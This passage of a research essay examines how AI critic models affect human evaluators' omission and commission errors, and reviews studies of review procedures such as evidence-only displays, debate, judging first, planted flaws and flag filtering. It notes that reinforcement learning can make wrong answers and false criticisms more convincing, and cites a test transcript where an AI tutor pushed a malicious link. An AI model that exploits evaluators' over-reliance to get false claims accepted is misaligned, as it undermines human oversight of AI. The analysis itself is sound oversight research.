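Training could make the remaining false flags more persuasive. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic only to imitate criticisms written by people, and thought it unlikely to produce any that a person would not have written. Later critics, including CriticGPT, were trained with reinforcement learning on human ratings, which rewards any flag that raters accept, whether or not it is true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that similar training made wrong answers more convincing, and the same could happen to wrong criticisms.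 The inserted bugs gave CriticGPT's raters some protection, but not against false claims about other parts of the code.

However, the commission rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rate of 40% can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. If the number of false flags falls from 100 to below 40, the number of commission errors must also fall, however convincing the remaining flags are. False flags that are hard to refute can therefore make commission errors a larger share of the total, but they cannot offset a large gain in precision.

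Some false flags may also become easier to check, because a critic that can run code can attach a failing test for the evaluator to rerun. Critics cannot do this for matters of judgement, such as whether a historical argument is one-sided.

The strongest reason to expect commission errors to increase relative to omission errors is that the answers are improving too. If better answers contain 20 flaws instead of 200, the thorough critic misses only one, but it may still raise about 60 false flags, because most false flags concern passages with nothing wrong in them. Evaluators would then make about one omission error and 30 commission errors. Even with the cautious critic, they would make about 4 commission errors and 3.6 omission errors, compared with one commission error for every nine omission errors before. To prevent this shift, developers would have to reduce false flags as fast as the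 answering model reduces real flaws.

### What researchers have measured with recent critics

Most measurements of recent critics concern the critics alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex, with special tools and access to the codebase, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, so some progress has reduced both unflagged flaws and false flags. But Trębacz and colleagues did not measure how often programmers overlooked flaws after a clean review or changed sound code because of a false alarm. Litvak, Yang and colleagues, and Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI reviewers without evaluators using them.

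No study appears to have tracked evaluators' omission and commission rates across critics of rising ability. The experiments with evaluators each tested too narrow a range of critics to show a trend. Saunders and colleagues trained models at five levels of ability but used only the best one to assist people. Tufano and colleagues tested only one AI critic, GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues varied how much their critic reported, but did not track both error rates as critics became more capable.

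A rough estimate has to combine figures from different sources. In the prescribing experiment, medical students with faulty alerts made omission errors in 77.8% of cases and commission errors in 64.3%. If evaluators erred at the same rates with a critic that matched Codex's precision and recall in CodeReviewBench, they would make about 103 omission errors and 21 commission errors on a batch with 200 flaws. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which had 57.9% precision and 63.0% recall in the From Static to Dynamic benchmark, they would make about 58 omission errors and 59 commission errors.

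The two benchmarks define real flaws differently, and students prescribing medicines are a poor stand-in for experienced code reviewers. The number of commission errors with Codex is still fairly certain to be low, because evaluators have only 33 false flags to endorse. The figure of 103 omission errors is less certain, because it depends on how many of the 133 unflagged flaws evaluators find on their own.

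## Review procedures that reduce one error or both

How developers organise a review, including what evaluators see and when, affects both how many unflagged flaws evaluators find and how many false flags they endorse. Researchers have tested most of these review procedures with AI verdicts or recommendations, not with lists of flaws, so the results apply to critics mainly by analogy.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

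A critic normally presents a conclusion and the evidence for it. Developers could show evaluators only the evidence, such as a quotation from a source or the output of a test, and let them draw their own conclusions. This should mainly reduce commission errors, because the critic gives evaluators no false conclusion to endorse.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested the idea on 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini model had written in reply to users. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. To measure its confidence, they ran it 50 times per sentence and calculated how often the valid runs agreed. Its confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and it judged only 60.5% of those correctly. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated sentences. One group had no help, and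 the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

| Accuracy on the 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |

Evidence without reasoning or verdicts was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts led to over-reliance, and accuracy rose by about 15 points when the AI was right but fell by about 16 when it was wrong. A verdict alone had no significant harmful effect, but a verdict with a confidence score did.

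The advantage of showing evidence alone depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the rates in the table, the fuller display would produce more correct ratings overall if the AI were right about more than roughly 74% of sentences. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone where the fact-checker was more confident. But people who see verdicts tend to repeat the AI's mistakes, and these consistent errors do more damage in training than scattered ones.

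The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, which included a confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Developers who employ experienced evaluators may therefore gain little from this procedure. Every form of help also slowed raters down, and evidence slowed them more than most.

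Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among raters working without AI help, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% for those who weren't). Raters who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

The published results do not show which of the two errors the evidence reduced, because they pool cases where the fact-checker cleared an inaccurate sentence with cases where it condemned an accurate one. The 64.0% could therefore hide that one error became less common and the other more common. The raw data could separate the two, since every sentence has a reference label. Raters also judged one sentence at a time, so they had little opportunity to overlook part of the text. An evaluator who receives evidence only about the flagged passages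 of a long answer gets no help with the rest.

Jain and colleagues also tried to save effort by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and asking people only about the rest. This was 89.3% accurate with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes, which made up about 125 of its 236 errors, as calculated from the published accuracies.

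### Dividing the task

Another procedure is to divide an answer or question into parts and have people judge some of them separately. This should reduce omission errors, because evaluators have to look at parts they might otherwise skip.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing people the AI's suggestions. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual research, long texts, and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, one group saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. For another group, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them all. A person then answered the subtasks where the model's confidence was lowest, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the results into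 a final answer.

| Accuracy | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers helped significantly only when the AI was right, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. Under a stricter definition, people over-rely when they do worse with wrong assistance than with none. Participants did not over-rely in that sense, since they did slightly better even when the AI was wrong, though the difference could be due to chance. But the display did little to help them catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

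The subtasks did not lead to over-reliance, but they did not improve accuracy either. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of over-reliance to participants working without seeing the model's answers, yet they describe an interface in which each subtask displayed the AI's proposed answer. The result is also hard to interpret because GPT-5-mini answered most of the subtasks and wrote the final answer. In the larger observational comparison by Shi and colleagues, a similar method was associated with much lower accuracy on items the AI got wrong.

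The subtask method got all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A critic that decides which parts of an answer people should inspect could cause omission errors in the same way.

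Dividing the task may still suit answers whose parts are largely independent. Doing so raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on 20 questions that required looking up facts, but lowered it from 50% to 8% on 12 graduate-level science questions. These samples are tiny, but a difference in this direction makes sense. An evaluator who had to record a judgement on every function in a program would probably notice more flaws within functions, but the review would take longer and could still miss a flaw in how two functions interact.

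### Arguing both sides

Developers can also give evaluators an argument against each AI claim. When a critic model flags a flaw in a passage, a second model would generate an argument that the passage is sound. This should reduce commission errors, because the evaluator sees both sides.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a version of this with 192 people who each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first answered alone. Half then read AI-written arguments for both options, and everyone discussed the question with a language model before answering again. When asked directly, the model chose the right option for three of each person's four questions.

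People's final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the arguments did not significantly affect how much people improved. The model alone scored 75%. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. If the whole four-point difference came from that quarter of the questions, the improvement on them would be about 16 points. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to compare accuracy on those questions separately, so the result needs replication.

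The arguments seem to have worked by making people more cautious. After the discussion, participants typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about five if they had not read the arguments, and by about three if they had. Such caution can reduce accuracy when the model is usually right. Participants with the arguments gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers because they underrated good answers.

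Jain and colleagues tried something similar by showing raters two fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. Raters did not over-rely on either, but they did no better than unaided raters when the AI was right. The display contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored it. An evaluator with ten flags to check would face the same problem if each came with a rebuttal.

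In a second study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help people investigate its answers for themselves. They gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each, along with GPT-4's answers, which were right three quarters of the time. Participants spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, and half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful.

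Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, including among people who received $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's argument. Many false flags could lead evaluators to the same mistake. For example, the criticism about climate models correctly described a bias but wrongly said that a paper had not corrected it. An evaluator who looked up the bias would find plenty of support for the true part of the criticism.

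Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's accuracy, but the result raises the question of whether people should investigate before they see the AI's answer.

### Reviewing before seeing the critique

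An evaluator can review the answer and record any flaws before seeing the critic's list, then revise the review after reading it. This procedure could reduce errors of omission, because the list cannot narrow the first search, and errors of commission, because an evaluator who has already formed a view of a passage can compare that view with the critic's claim.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which trainee teachers read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error.

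| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan and reason, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct plan and reason, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as a third group that worked without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse than that group. Trainees who judged first still abandoned a correct answer in 10.3% of cases with misleading advice. When the advice was good, judging first did not make trainees perform significantly worse, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest decline.

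*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar result for judgements about whether defendants were guilty. When the AI was wrong, participants were more accurate if they judged the case before seeing its assessment. *First Impressions* (2026) finds that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when the summaries came first and when they were negative. A list of flaws is always negative, so its timing may matter more than the timing of other kinds of AI advice.

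These experiments measured how people respond to advice on a fixed question, but an evaluator reviewing a long answer also has to search for errors. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) provides some evidence on searching with an aid. Students learned to recognise cancers in mammograms and then searched images, a tenth of which contained one. An aid marked suspicious areas, but sometimes marked the wrong area or nothing. Students missed fewer cancers when they had to search each image before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared from the start, especially where the marks were wrong. False alarms did not increase.

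Making the aid optional worked less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, students searched first and could then choose to see the marks. They chose to see them on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%. Evaluators who consult a critic only when they feel unsure would probably make fewer commission errors too, but they would miss many correct flags.

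People may also search less carefully the first time if they expect help afterwards. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people looked at less of an image when they expected an aid afterwards than when they had none. Developers could counter this by showing the critic's list after only some reviews, chosen at random, so that evaluators don't know during their first search whether a list will follow. The reviews without a list would also provide the unassisted baseline.

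People still move towards the AI's judgement after making a careful one of their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists who had recorded their own assessment moved about halfway to the AI's on average, and further under time pressure. There is another reason to expect a first judgement to protect less against commission errors than Yan found. The trainees in Yan's study had considered the same options that the AI recommended, whereas an evaluator may never have thought about the flaw that a false flag describes.

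The main drawback is the extra time. In Tufano and colleagues' study of code review, reviewers already took longer with GPT-4's list than without one. An evaluator who completed an unaided review and then checked the list would probably take longer than either. This gives up some of the time that critics are supposed to save, so developers may want to reserve the procedure for answers where a missed flaw would have serious consequences.

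### Planting flaws that the critic does not flag

To reduce omission errors, developers can insert a known flaw into some answers, leave it off the critic's list, and tell evaluators afterwards whether they found it. This measures how often evaluators miss unflagged flaws and shows them that the critic's list can be incomplete.

The evidence for the second effect is indirect. Translators accepted fewer of the AI's marks just after a planted error, and students checked a life-support aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail. Verbal warnings seem less dependable. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild statement about the aid's drawbacks had no effect, but a stronger warning reduced over-reliance. Training about the two errors reduced only commission errors in Skitka's simulator, so it cannot replace practice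 at finding what an aid has missed.

Planting flaws also makes flaws more common, which may help evaluators catch the real ones. Kunar recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when a hundredth did. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers contain an unflagged flaw, and developers plant flaws in another 100. If evaluators missed flaws at the same rates, they would miss about 1.6 of the ten real flaws instead of three.

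That is a small benefit for the work of creating and verifying 100 flaws and then removing the altered answers from the training data. Planting flaws just to make them more frequent is therefore not worthwhile unless each missed flaw is very harmful. Far fewer planted flaws would be enough for feedback and a rough estimate of the omission rate.

The planted flaws have to resemble the ones the critic misses. An error as obvious as the squirrels in the translation study would mostly test whether people read the text. Frequent checks could also make evaluators too suspicious. Students who expected their aid to miss failures, for example, reported some that had not happened. Developers can check for this by including sound answers and counting how often evaluators report flaws in them.

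### Filtering flags with a second critic

A second AI model can check each flag and delete those it considers false before the evaluator sees the list. This should reduce commission errors by leaving fewer false flags to endorse. The evaluator may also take the remaining flags more seriously. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a software developer describes getting so many false alarms that people start ignoring the feedback and miss real problems.

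The filter also deletes correct flags, which can cause evaluators to miss more flaws. Suppose a critic raises 100 correct flags and 40 false ones, and a filter deletes 10 of the correct flags and 24 of the false ones. Precision rises from 71% to 85%. If evaluators endorse 40% of false flags, commission errors fall by about ten, from 16 to about six. But if they would have accepted 90% of the deleted correct flags and can find only 10% of those flaws unaided, they miss eight more flaws. The result is worse overall if a missed flaw does substantially more harm than a commission error.

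This filter would look like a clear success if judged on precision alone, which is the problem that *We Fixed the Scorer First* warns about. The paper's experiment, with only eight cases, also shows how hard it is to tell why a second pass helps. One explanation was that the second model benefited from seeing a list from a different family of models. It found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts with the list and 18 of 24 without it, but chance could easily explain the difference.

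An AI filter is also likely to leave the most convincing false flags in place. Song and colleagues' tests and the AAAI-26 trial suggest that AI models often fail to catch false criticisms. If the filter makes the same mistake as the critic, it will approve the false flag, and evaluators who know a second model has checked the flag may trust it more.

Filters that run a test avoid some of these problems, because a failing test is evidence that does not depend on a second model's opinion. If no test can settle a doubtful flag, the software could move it to a separate list instead of deleting it. Evaluators could then still consult it, although Kunar's students rarely used optional help. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes automatic filtering of AI comments by quality as a key direction for future research, and says that existing methods for judging comments were mostly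 developed for human-written ones.

A filter would be less risky if evaluators reviewed the answer first. If that review let them find 40% of the affected flaws without a flag, instead of 10%, the ten deleted correct flags would cause five additional misses instead of eight. The filter would also leave evaluators fewer false flags to check, which would recover some of the time spent on their own review.

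| Procedure | Error it should reduce | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without verdicts | Mainly commission | Moderate for less practised raters, but the benefit vanished with practice and the results do not separate the two errors |
| Dividing the task | Omission | Weak and conflicting, with complete failure on questions about suspicious behaviour |
| Arguing both sides | Mainly commission | Weak, resting on one unplanned comparison with no significant overall gain |
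| Reviewing before seeing the critique | Both | Moderate, with consistent results from teaching, legal and image-search tasks, though not from reviews with a critic |
| Planting unflagged flaws | Omission | Indirect, from translation, a life-support simulation and image search |
| Filtering flags with a second critic | Commission, with a risk of more missed flaws | Weak, resting mainly on reasoning and on tests of AI models without evaluators |
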